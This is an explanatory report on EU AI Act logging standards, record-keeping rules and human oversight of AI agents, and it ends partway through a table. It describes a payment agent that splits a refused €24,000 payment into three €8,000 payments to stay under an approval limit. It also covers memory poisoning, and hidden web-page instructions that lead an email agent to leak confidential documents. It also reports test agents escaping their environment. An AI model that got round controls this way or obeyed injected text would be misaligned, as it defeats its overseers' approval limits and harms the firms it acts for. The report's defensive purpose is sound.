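Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 gives a presumption of conformity yet. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, and is listed as a final draft in the project entries from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* and *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body. CEN sent prEN 18229-1 to its members for comment in May 2026 and has provisionally scheduled publication for 30 May 2027. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox dated 2 December, reports that EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal. That standard is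 on quality management and does not cover logging.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, roughly five months before the Commission's citation. If the logging standard comes out on schedule and takes as long to be cited, providers of Annex III systems will have about a month between its citation and their deadline. Most of them will have to design their logs from the drafts.

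CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups:

- **Operation.** Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests.
- **Automated monitoring.** Signs of an adversarial attack, unwanted bias, inputs outside the domain the system was built for, and model drift, where performance changes over time.
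- **Human oversight.** Actions by the people who supervise the system, such as overriding an output.

The triggers for requests and outcomes would have recorded BankGPT's unsuitable advice even though no error occurred. Many of the other triggers work only if the provider has built a way to detect the problem. A system with no bias monitor, for example, will never log a bias alert, so the absence of alerts doesn't show that the system is unbiased.

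VDE, a German technology association that also sells consulting on these rules, summarises what log entries should contain in three categories in its *EU AI Act* (2025). Error details include the code, message, severity and system state. The error-handling record covers what failed, what the system tried next, whether it told the user, and whether it recovered. Context includes timestamps and identifiers for the components and, where privacy permits, the user.

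The November draft also requires documentation that could help an auditor as much as the log entries do. The provider must justify how it chose which events to log, how accurate its timestamps are, and what limits it placed on storage. It must also specify what the system does if the log's memory fills up. If an auditor finds no entry for some kind of event, they can then check whether the event never happened or the provider chose not to record it.

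CEN's draft covers one gap in the bank's log because its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. BankGPT's pilot was due to end on 31 March, so a system built on this definition could record that the assistant was still running on 1 April. The draft would also require providers to reassess regularly which events they log.

The scope of prEN 18229-1 is narrower than in older guidance. AESIA's guide gives it a longer title that includes transparency and human oversight, but the 2026 draft covers only logging. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists human oversight as a separate Part 3, with public comments open until 7 October 2026.

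### Two worked records

AESIA's guide is the most concrete official help available, though it dates from December 2025, before the amendment. It lists 19 attributes that records of AI systems often contain, labelled (a) to (s), and sketches records for a system that helps decide staff promotions and one that delivers insulin to diabetic patients. The table applies the whole list to both systems, using invented values where AESIA's sketches have no matching entry.

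| Attribute | Staff promotion | Insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Identifier | PR-20417 | IN-88213 |
| (b) Who or what logged it | HR reviewer 14 | Pump controller |
| (c) Description | Assessment of one candidate | One dose |
| (d) Structure | Structured form, version 3 | Device event, version 2 |
| (e) Context and purpose | 2028 promotion round; detecting bias | Automatic dosing; detecting danger to the patient |
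| (f) History of the record | Created, then opened twice | Created, then copied to the clinic |
| (g) Date and time | 18 January 2028, 10:42 | 5 September 2028, 07:15 |
| (h) Model, version and settings | Ranking model 2.3, settings file 9 | Dosing model 4.1, target range |
| (i) Input data | Candidate profile 311 | Glucose level before the dose |
| (j) Source of the input | HR database | Glucose sensor |
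| (k) Type of input | Education, experience, skills | Number, in mg/dL |
| (l) Output | Score and assessors' comments | Type and amount of insulin |
| (m) Quality of the result | Share of scores that assessors changed | Glucose level after the dose |
| (n) Technical performance | Response time, error rate | Response time, lost sensor signals |
| (o) Security and privacy | Reviewer's login and permissions | Device authentication |
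| (p) Alerts | One gender promoted unusually often | Glucose too low, or doses too frequent |
| (q) Related records | The final promotion decision | The doctor's change to the prescribed dose |
| (r) Other evidence needed | Reasons for the decision | Other medicines, changes in diet |
| (s) Retrieval | Storage location | Storage location |

The promotion system falls under Annex III, so its logging duties start on 2 December 2027. The vendor is the provider, and the employer is the deployer. The reasons for the decision are the most valuable entry for a rejected candidate, but a manager has to write them because the software cannot produce them. Article 12 covers only events that the system records automatically, so an employer that wants the reasons in the log must add a field and make managers fill it in. The alert about one group being promoted unusually often depends on each candidate's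 gender or ethnicity, which the candidate's profile, as AESIA sketches it, does not contain. Data protection law especially restricts the use of ethnicity data.

The insulin system should count as high-risk under the medical device rules, because a failure could endanger the patient. If so, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The Commission might limit some of the manufacturer's duties before then if it decides that medical device law already gives equal protection. A severe drop in blood sugar can cause lasting damage, so under CEN's draft the manufacturer might have to plan for logs to be kept for more than six months.

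It is harder to say who must keep the logs. The Act does not count someone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer, so a patient with a pump at home has no duty to keep its logs. If the clinic manages the device, it may be the deployer. If neither the clinic nor the manufacturer controls the log, because the entries stay on the pump, nobody seems to have a duty to keep it under Articles 19 and 26(6). Manufacturers could avoid this by having the device send its log to the clinic, as in row (f), but this would mean transferring health data.

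Neither of AESIA's examples includes the model version, even though it is attribute (h) on the list. If a pump gave too much insulin in September after an update in August, an investigator would need the model version before almost any other field. AESIA stresses that its examples are illustrative, and a provider that copied them without checking the full list would leave this field out.

### Does Article 12 require tamper-proof logs?

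Some companies that sell tamper-evident logging argue that Article 12 implicitly requires it. They reason that logs exist to make a system traceable, and that nobody can rely on a log its keeper could rewrite without detection, so the duty to log must include a duty to protect the log from changes.

The text of Article 12 does not support that conclusion, because it does not mention integrity, signatures or hash chains. Two of the article's three purposes can also be served well without such safeguards. A provider studying how its product performs, or a deployer checking on daily operation, mostly needs accurate data and has little reason to deceive itself. The case for safeguards is stronger for the third purpose, spotting risks, because an authority may have to rely on a log kept by the company it is investigating. Article 15 does require cybersecurity for high-risk systems, but it is aimed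 at outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, not at a provider's own administrator who edits an old entry.

The draft standards go a little further. Under ISO/IEC 24970's November text, organisations must identify their requirements for protecting the integrity and confidentiality of logs. The text lists checks for tampering only among the things that logging "can include", which in a standard means they are possible, not required. CEN's draft has a clause on log protection. If the final version requires tamper evidence, providers will have to supply it to get the presumption of conformity, though they could prove compliance another way.

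AESIA lists integrity among its principles for good records. It gives conventional advice: control access, keep redundant servers, and let people work from a copy to protect the original. It also suggests assigning record capture to someone outside the team that develops or administers the system. That costs little and would prevent some of the tampering that sellers of hash chains worry about.

As of December 2026, a vendor is wrong to tell the bank that it must buy a tamper-evident log to comply with Article 12. The bank may still want one for use in disputes.

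### Record-keeping duties outside the EU

The US, for example, has explicit record-keeping rules for stockbrokers. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokerage firms to keep many electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase. Since amendments in 2022, firms can instead use a system that logs the time and author of every change and deletion, so that they can recreate the original.

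Firms dispute which AI outputs count as records. The rule covers communications that a firm sends or receives "relating to its business as such", including internal memoranda, and firms must keep them for at least three years. If a broker sends a client an email that a model drafted, the firm clearly has to keep the email. It is harder to say whether the firm must also keep the prompt, the drafts the broker rejected, or the summaries that meeting software writes automatically.

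On a narrow reading, AI-generated drafts and summaries are working notes that firms never had to keep, and storing them all would fill archives with errors that nobody relied on. On a broad reading, a summary that the software sends to everyone in a meeting is an internal communication, even though no person wrote it. The broad reading seems safer for summaries that staff circulate or act on, but it is much less convincing for a rejected draft that only one person saw.

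FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, asked firms for comments on AI-generated meeting summaries and transcripts in April 2025. In December 2025 it suggested, as good practice, that firms using generative AI consider keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used, but it did not settle what the rule requires. Investment advisers follow a different SEC rule, 204-2, which covers narrower categories of communication but generally requires firms to keep them for five years. The same meeting summary could therefore be a required record at a brokerage but not at an advisory firm.

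Elsewhere, the duties vary in what they cover and how long records must be kept. Under California regulations that took effect in October 2025, employers must keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum. These regulations would cover a promotion system like AESIA's. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require a provider that gives a user AI-generated content without a visible label to keep the related logs for at least six months. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies with high-impact systems to keep documents showing what they did to make those systems safe and reliable. That duty is closer to the AI Act's technical documentation requirement than to Article 12's requirement for automatic logs.

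## How does overseeing an AI agent differ from overseeing a single model?

A system that scores candidates for promotion returns a number, and a manager decides what to do with it. Companies have a familiar routine for overseeing such a system. They test it before release on cases with known answers, then check a sample of its outputs and track its error rate once people are using it. The same routine for BankGPT would use its 600 test questions before release and then, say, a weekly sample of conversations and a count of complaints. The routine works because a reviewer can judge each answer more or less by itself, and a wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody relies on it.

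Neither condition holds once the bank lets the assistant order credit checks and file applications, which makes it an agent.

### From single answers to whole runs

An agent works in many steps, and each builds on the one before. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents one inventory figure and, as a result, orders far too much stock or too little. The error rate for single steps is also a poor guide to how often whole runs succeed. If every step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step run is free of errors only about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and a 50-step run about 36%. In practice errors aren't independent, since an agent may notice its own mistake or compound it, so a company has to measure success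 over complete runs.

With tools, these errors have effects outside the conversation. IMDA distinguishes agents that can only read data from agents that can change it, and asks how easily each change can be reversed. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email it sent to a customer.

An agent also acts on the authority of a person or organisation, called its principal, so a reviewer has to check whether each action stayed within what the principal allowed. For example, an agent can pay the right supplier the right amount without anyone having authorised the payment.

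The principal may never have dealt with the agent that acted, because agents can call other agents. One agent might split a task among several specialist agents and pass them whatever data they seem to need, including data the less secure ones should not hold. Agents can also work against each other. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks them. Each may be doing its own job well, so tests of either agent alone would not reveal the conflict.

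Some agents keep a memory across sessions. A false note that an agent saved in March can influence a payment in June, and a reviewer who reads only the June session will not find the cause of the mistake. Attackers can also plant such notes, a technique security specialists call memory poisoning.

Finally, IMDA warns that agents' speed makes it hard to detect and prevent an unauthorised action before it causes harm. It also warns that people who have to watch agents continuously tend to tire of the alerts or trust the agent too readily.

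An agent's run can fail even though every step looks acceptable. Suppose the bank has an agent that pays suppliers, and any payment above €10,000 needs a manager's approval. The agent receives a valid invoice for €24,000. The payment system refuses the payment, so the agent makes three payments of €8,000. An auditor who samples any one of them will find a genuine supplier, a genuine invoice and an amount under the limit. Only someone who looks at all three together can see that €24,000 left the bank without a manager's approval. The agent may not have been trying to evade the rule, because splitting the sum is an obvious way to finish the task after a refusal.

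Reviewers therefore need the trace, which is the linked record of every step in an agent's run, including the steps of any agents it delegated to. Testing also has to cover the whole run. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes the whole task, follows company policy and uses its tools properly.

These test results go out of date sooner than a single model's. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for the financial system, published guidance on AI in October 2026. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports the FSB's warning that agents' capabilities may change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. If the bank gives its payment agent access to email, the tests the agent passed in spring no longer fully cover what it can do, even if the underlying model is the same.

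### Four levels of human involvement

Companies often use the vague phrase "a human in the loop". The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, uses more precise terms. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), IOSCO issued the toolkit on 25 May 2026 as non-binding help for its members, and it covers every type of AI system, including agents. Mondaq reproduces IOSCO's definitions of four levels of human involvement. The examples and the requirements for the record in the table apply those definitions to the paying agent.

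| Level | IOSCO's definition, in short | The paying agent | What the record has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in control | The system cannot act, and a person uses its output or ignores it | Drafts a list of payments, and a clerk makes them | The recommendation, what the clerk did, and the reason for any difference |
| Human in the loop | The system acts only if a person approves | Prepares a payment and waits | The exact payment proposed, what the approver saw, who approved it and when, and that the payment made was the same one |
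| Human on the loop | The system acts unless a person disapproves | Announces a payment and makes it ten minutes later | When the notice reached someone, who was on duty, how long they had, and whether an objection stopped the payment |
| Human out of the loop | The system acts without human involvement | Pays at once | Who allowed this and within what limits, every payment, and any later checks |

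The two middle levels have similar names but differ in what happens when nobody responds. If the manager is at lunch, an agent with a human in the loop waits, while an agent with a human on the loop makes the payment. The record for on-the-loop oversight therefore has to show that a person could have objected and chose not to, which leaves no trace unless it is deliberately logged. Without the time of the notice and the name of the person on duty, an investigator cannot distinguish a manager who considered the payment from one who never saw it.

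At the out-of-the-loop level, no human approves individual payments. The only human decision is the earlier one to let the agent work alone, so the log entry for that decision and its limits has to be the main evidence in a dispute.

IOSCO's levels describe how a system acts on a particular recommendation, but an agent may act hundreds of times in a run. It therefore makes more sense to assign a level to each kind of action than to the whole agent. The bank might let the paying agent read invoices with no person in the loop, but keep a person in the loop when it adds a new supplier's account number.

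IMDA has its own four levels, which don't match IOSCO's. A person approves every action at the first level, significant steps at the second, and only critical steps at the third. At the fourth, the agent needs no approval while a person observes. IMDA's levels mostly measure how often the agent must stop for approval, whereas IOSCO's depend on what happens if nobody responds. A firm could describe any of IMDA's first three levels as having a human in the loop, so an auditor should ask which actions the phrase covers.

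### The working parts

**Identity.** If the bank let its paying agent log in as the accountant who set it up, the agent's payments would appear under the accountant's name, and nobody could tell from the log which payments the accountant had made. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, IMDA advises giving the agent its own identity and credentials and making sure that staff can attribute every logged action. The record must also link the agent to its principal, or the bank will know which program paid but not on whose behalf. IMDA also warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply with no central management. A register naming an owner for each identity would help the bank find an agent that a former employee left running.

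**Permissions.** Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, want companies to separate access from authority. The paying agent may need access to the payment system to read balances without having authority to make payments. If only a written instruction prevents it from paying, it can still do so if it misreads the instruction or an attacker gives it a new one. The lawyers therefore recommend backing instructions with technical limits. In the OpenClaw advice, IMDA likewise prefers controls in the surrounding system to instructions in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget".

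Limits are easiest to set when an agent has a short list of tools. They are much harder to set for an agent that operates a computer through its screen and browser, because it can do nearly anything a person at that computer could do. A company can still restrict the accounts such an agent logs in to.

**Approval gates.** An approval gate is a point at which an agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. It is most useful just before an irreversible step. According to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), the FSB's June draft guidance suggested requiring approval for high-risk actions such as financial transactions above certain thresholds. The final version, as summarised in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, calls for clear, risk-based triggers. Thresholds need careful wording. In the split invoice example, a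 threshold for single payments let €24,000 through, while a threshold for the total paid against one invoice would have stopped the second instalment.

In a case study presented by IMDA, Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, sorted its work in this way before handing its internal IT requests to an agent. It scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

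Dayos reports what it saved in licence fees but no error rates, so the case illustrates a method but is weak evidence that the method works. Dayos treats actions in its lowest tier as fully reversible and has the person who made the request confirm the result. That check would fail if an impostor requested a password reset, because the impostor would confirm it. The company could later withdraw the access, but it could not undo the disclosure of anything the impostor had already read.

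Someone or something has to monitor an agent's run while it can still be corrected. No person can read every step of a fast agent, so a program usually has to watch first and alert a person when it finds something odd. At the bank, the program could keep a running total of payments to each supplier and flag any account number that the agent has not paid before. IMDA suggests introducing agents gradually, which gives staff time to learn which alerts matter before there are too many to read.

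Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published a letter in October 2026 asking for an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person halt a model mid-task. The brake would work without relying on the model to recognise its own mistake, according to Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls*.

Stopping an agent is harder than stopping a chatbot, because the work may be half done. If the bank halts its agent after the second payment of €8,000, it has to be able to tell from the trace that a third was still to come and that the supplier is €8,000 short. The halt also has to reach any agents that the first one called, or they will carry on with their parts of the task. The bank can't be sure that it can stop an agent until it has tried to during a run. IMDA similarly advises testing the other controls before deployment, by attempting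 forbidden actions and seeing whether the restrictions hold.

### Do people check what they approve?

Approval gates are useful only if the people approving actions pay attention. IOSCO acknowledges that overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Figures from real use are worrying but can be interpreted in more than one way.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. That figure doesn't measure carelessness, because careful users would also have approved 93% if that share of the requests were harmless. To learn whether users check requests, a company has to know how many they should have refused.

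An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), tracked how users of the same product changed with experience. New users let the agent run without asking for any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. In IOSCO's terms, these users had moved from in the loop to on the loop or beyond, without any committee deciding that they should.

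This interpretation is plausible, but an interruption may also mean that the user changed their mind or wanted to add a detail. These users were mostly programmers, who can often test the agent's code and restore an earlier version, whereas the manager of the payment agent can do neither.

In the same study, Anthropic had its own model classify nearly a million tool calls (requests from an agent to another program) that customers' agents had made through its API. About 73% appeared to have some kind of human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic thinks the 73% figure is probably too high, because its model tends to overestimate human involvement. The 0.8% figure is more encouraging, because if so few actions are irreversible, a company could have people check those few properly.

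Experiments can show whether people catch mistakes, because the researchers know where the mistakes are. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Participants could take part in the planning, the execution, both or neither, depending on their group. Involving people helped when the plan was good and they could step in during execution, but participants also tended to trust plans that merely looked plausible. An approval screen that neatly summarizes the agent's plan may well encourage the same misplaced trust.

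People are more cautious in surveys. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites one in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order for them. The survey asked people in advance whether they would hand over a purchase, which is quite different from showing them their fortieth approval request of the day.

IMDA now recommends that companies monitor how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. A manager who approves a 12-page contract in four seconds has not read it. But a slow approval doesn't show that the manager read the contract, because they may have been doing something else. A more direct test would be to plant requests that break the rules and count how many the reviewers approve. The company would need to mark these requests as tests in the log and make sure that the agent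 could not carry them out.

The easiest improvement is probably for agents to request human approval less often. A manager who sees five requests a day, all for large payments or new accounts, has a fair chance of reading them. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

### Employee, insider or software?

Chandrasekhar and colleagues would adapt the controls companies already use for staff to AI agents. Like a new employee, an agent would have defined authority and supervision. The company would test it periodically under realistic and hostile conditions to see whether it protects sensitive information and defers to human approval. If it exceeded its authority, the company could restrict, retrain, suspend or decommission it. The approach is attractive partly because large firms already have the people and procedures for it. The lawyers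 insist that handing work to an agent does not reduce the company's legal obligations.

The FSB's June draft took a similar view, saying that firms could adapt their HR controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The October version dropped the phrase and warned that AI agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. An accountant who reaches a €10,000 limit understands that it exists so that a manager sees large payments, and probably fears for their job as well. The bank cannot count on an agent to have that understanding or that fear.

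Treating an agent as an employee also raises a worry about blame. GRC Report, a trade publication on compliance, argues that an organisation chart listing an agent as an employee will "muddy every investigation that follows", and that firms should manage a vendor's agent as third-party software, with checks on the supplier and contractual protections. This is a good argument against the chart, but it has less force against Chandrasekhar and colleagues, who apply employee controls to agents without shifting any responsibility to the agent.

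Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's letter, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, compares a model to a person inside the company whose access makes them dangerous. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* explains that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, malicious or not. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* quotes his starting assumption: "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start." Under that assumption, the company holds the permissions where the model cannot alter them, and a model that may recommend a transaction need not be able to execute it.

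The letter followed an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nadella also wants every meaningful action to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence", but a tamper-evident log can reveal tampering without being able to prevent it. Microsoft sells AI models and infrastructure to companies, so it has a commercial interest in how they build such controls, though the engineering case for them doesn't depend on that interest.

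The third position is about what the law already requires of the company, not the nature of the agent. The UK's competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications regulators work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to personal agents, which act for individual users. The DRCF followed it with a letter to ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026). Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that the regulators expect firms to engage with them early, meet the applicable requirements before launch, and check later product changes against those requirements.

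Meta's personal agent, Muse, was an early test of this approach. After talks with the competition regulator, Meta amended its consumer terms, and it agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the data protection regulator. In the financial regulator's view, whether an agent needs authorisation depends on what it does. An assistant that explains a household's spending may not need authorisation, but it may if an update lets it help users apply for loans. The audit trail should record such an update as a change of legal status.

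Existing law leaves gaps. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, writes for the UK's data protection regulator that consumer agents raise novel questions, for instance about permissions that change as the agent works. Guidance is due in spring 2027. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a bill from two US senators, the AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October. Under the bill, companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability when those agents hack others. The law firm also notes that one large provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

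A company could adopt most of all three positions, since the UK regulators are concerned with who answers for the agent and the other two with how to control it. They disagree mainly over whether good conduct should earn an agent more freedom. Employers routinely give employees more authority after a good year. But if a company assumes that the model is compromised, a good year proves little, because an attack could still come later. The FSB's remark about new tools and prompts is another reason for caution, since the agent may have had different tools or prompts when it built its record. A sensible compromise would be to relax controls after a clean record only for reversible actions, and to restart the record whenever the model, tools or instructions change.

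### What governments have published

Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance for agents specifically. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the digital development ministry, dates the launch to 22 January. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework has four parts: limiting risks at the design stage, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users behave responsibly. The January version already covered human approval. Version 1.5 added the advice on measuring override rates and response times, and a section on risks from several agents interacting. IMDA describes the guidance as a living document.

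NIST has concentrated on the technical groundwork. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. The centre asked industry how companies should identify agents, control what they may do, and tie each action to an agent in a way that nobody can later deny. The paper sets no requirements, but it takes up a problem that Singapore's framework leaves mostly to each company, because an agent's identity is of little use to a reviewer if another company's systems can't recognise it.

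NIST's general, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework predates the current wave of agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written a profile extending it to systems that plan over many steps and act with less supervision. The profile includes policies on which decisions a company may delegate to an agent and which tools the agent may use. Because the profile is the university's work, a company that follows it can't claim to follow a NIST standard on agents.

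The FSB and IOSCO documents are not binding, but they may matter to a bank sooner than either country's framework because the bank's own supervisors are members of such bodies and may borrow their questions. The UK's statements are also only explanations, but the consumer, data protection and financial law behind them already binds companies. None of these documents gives a figure for how many approval requests one person can read and decide on in a day.

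## What must an agent's log contain?

Each of the bank's three €8,000 payments looked harmless until somebody compared them, and software can only compare them if their log entries are linked. An agent's log entries must also record more than a model's. The software described in *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which looks for gaps in companies' compliance with the AI Act, checks logs for six fields: the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. The paper calls these mandatory, although Article 12 contains no such list. They would be enough for a program that scores job candidates, but for an agent that makes payments they leave out whose authority it acted on and whether the payment matched the request.

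### A run as a tree of steps

Suppose an online shop uses agents to deal with complaints, and a customer asks for €40 back because a lamp arrived broken. A service agent looks up the order and passes the refund to a second agent, which has access to the payment system. The trace of this run has nine steps:

```
1 invoke_agent service-agent
├── 2 chat                      (model decides to look up the order)
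├── 3 execute_tool get_order
├── 4 chat                      (model decides to hand over the refund)
├── 5 invoke_agent refund-agent
│   ├── 6 chat                  (model asks for a refund)
│   ├── 7 check_refund_rule
│   └── 8 execute_tool issue_refund
└── 9 chat                      (model writes to the customer)
```

Engineers call each step a span. It has a start time, an end time and three identifiers. The trace identifier is the same for the whole run, the span identifier belongs to that step alone, and the parent identifier points to the step that started it. Step 8, the refund, has step 5 as its parent, and step 5 has step 1, so a reviewer can trace a suspicious payment back to the customer's request. These identifiers describe the structure of the record, "not business authority", according to the website AI Engineer. They show that the service agent called the refund agent, but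 not that the shop authorised the call.

A tree covers only one run, but a mistake may originate in an earlier run, as when an agent saves a false note in March and acts on it in June. Microsoft advises companies to give each conversation a stable identifier and to make the links go back as far as the agent's memory does. In practice, each stored note should include the identifier of the run that created it.

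### Shared names for the steps

The labels *invoke_agent*, *chat* and *execute_tool* come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains a common format for software monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI also name the fields inside each step, such as the agent's version and the conversation ID. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. Recording both would help a bank whose provider changes the model behind an API.

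Common names matter most when a run crosses from one company to another. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other programs. According to AAIF, the foundation that looks after MCP, the version of 28 July 2026 fixes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers inside a request. The refund's steps at the shop and at the payment company can then form a single trace tree, provided that both companies record and share them. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that workflows spanning several organisations have no common mechanism for combining the evidence.

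The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", so names can change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists an earlier release that replaced the field *gen_ai.system* with *gen_ai.provider.name*. An auditor who searched a year of logs for the old name would see the entries stop on the day of the upgrade and might suspect that someone had deleted the rest. Each entry should therefore state which version of the format it follows, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) requires of its decision record.

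Suppliers are adopting the conventions anyway. In October, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) introduced traces in this format for the company's API, hosted agents and developer kits.

A company that only switches tracing on will still miss things an auditor needs. Holloran explains that the conventions leave out messages, system instructions and the arguments of tool calls by default. Prompts often contain personal data and can be very large, and the firm that hosts the traces probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. These are good reasons to omit that content when the purpose is to find slow or expensive calls. The shop's trace, however, would record a successful refund without its amount. The list of operations that OpenTelemetry published in spring 2026 also has no name for an approval or a policy check, so the shop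 had to invent the label for step 7.

### The fields an agent adds

| Field | What to record | What it helps a reviewer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and delegated authority | Who the agent acts for, what they allowed, any limits and end date | Whether the agent was entitled to act |
| Context | Everything the model received for a call, with the source of each piece | What the model had to go on, and who supplied it |
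| Tool call | The call as the model requested it, as the controls permitted it and as the tool executed it | Where an action went wrong |
| Tool's reply | The full reply | Whether the agent could have noticed |
| Policy rule | The rule, its version and the result, including refusals | Why the action went ahead |
| Handoffs | What one agent passed to another, and with what authority | Where an instruction or a limit got lost |
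| Human interventions | Approvals, refusals, edits and interruptions, with the name, the time and what the person saw | Whether anyone really decided |
| Final effect | The resulting change, taken from the system that changed | What has to be put right |

The log needs to record the agent's **authority** at the moment it acts, because a permission can expire during a run or the principal can withdraw it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) identifies the validity of delegated authority at the time of use as one finding that a list of actions alone cannot support.

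An example from Microsoft shows why a log should record the source of each piece of **context**. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes the text back as trusted input, and the email agent then forwards confidential documents to outsiders. No step fails, so ordinary monitoring raises no alarm. An investigator could find the cause only if the log recorded that part of the email agent's context came from an unknown web page.

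**Tool calls** need to be logged in three versions because the model, the control and the tool are usually separate programs. Commercial software already does part of this. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a program that sits between agents and their tools and logs each call with the identity behind it and a status, which may be "denied by policy". The log should include refused calls because they can make later calls suspicious, as the refused payment of €24,000 does for the three payments after it in the split invoice case.

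A log needs to treat retries of tool calls differently from retries of model calls. Holloran advises engineers to record a model call and its automatic retries as one span, so that the measured time is the time the user waited. If a tool moves money, two attempts can mean two payments, so each attempt needs its own entry.

For **human interventions**, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that writes software security standards, that audit logs should capture the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. This works when a manager approves an action by pressing a button, but customers reply in sentences, which can be ambiguous. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which labels the steps in traces of agents that use tools, found that a customer's reply may supply a value, make a choice or authorise a change, and that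 it is often impossible to tell which from the trace. If the refund agent mentions the customer's Visa card and the customer answers "yes", they may be confirming the card or agreeing to the refund. The agent's software should ask for consent in a separate step and log only the answer to that step as consent.

The **final effect** is the field engineers are most likely to leave out, because the tool has already reported success. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) compared coding agents, customer service agents and agents that work in companies' browser-based systems. In all three settings, the records showed what the agent did more clearly than what the resulting change meant.

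### A refund of €40 that became €400

In the shop's run, the customer asked for €40 and received €400. The table shows the trace beside the chat transcript. Many companies would look at the transcript first, and some would have no other record.

| Step | In the trace | In the chat transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Service agent starts | Acts for the shop; has confirmed the customer's identity; may not pay refunds | The customer asks for €40 back for a broken lamp |
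| 2–3. Order lookup | Order 7731 comes to €400, of which the lamp is €40 | Nothing |
| 4–5. Handoff | Passes on the order number, the item and the amount; the refund agent may pay up to €50 without asking a person | Nothing |
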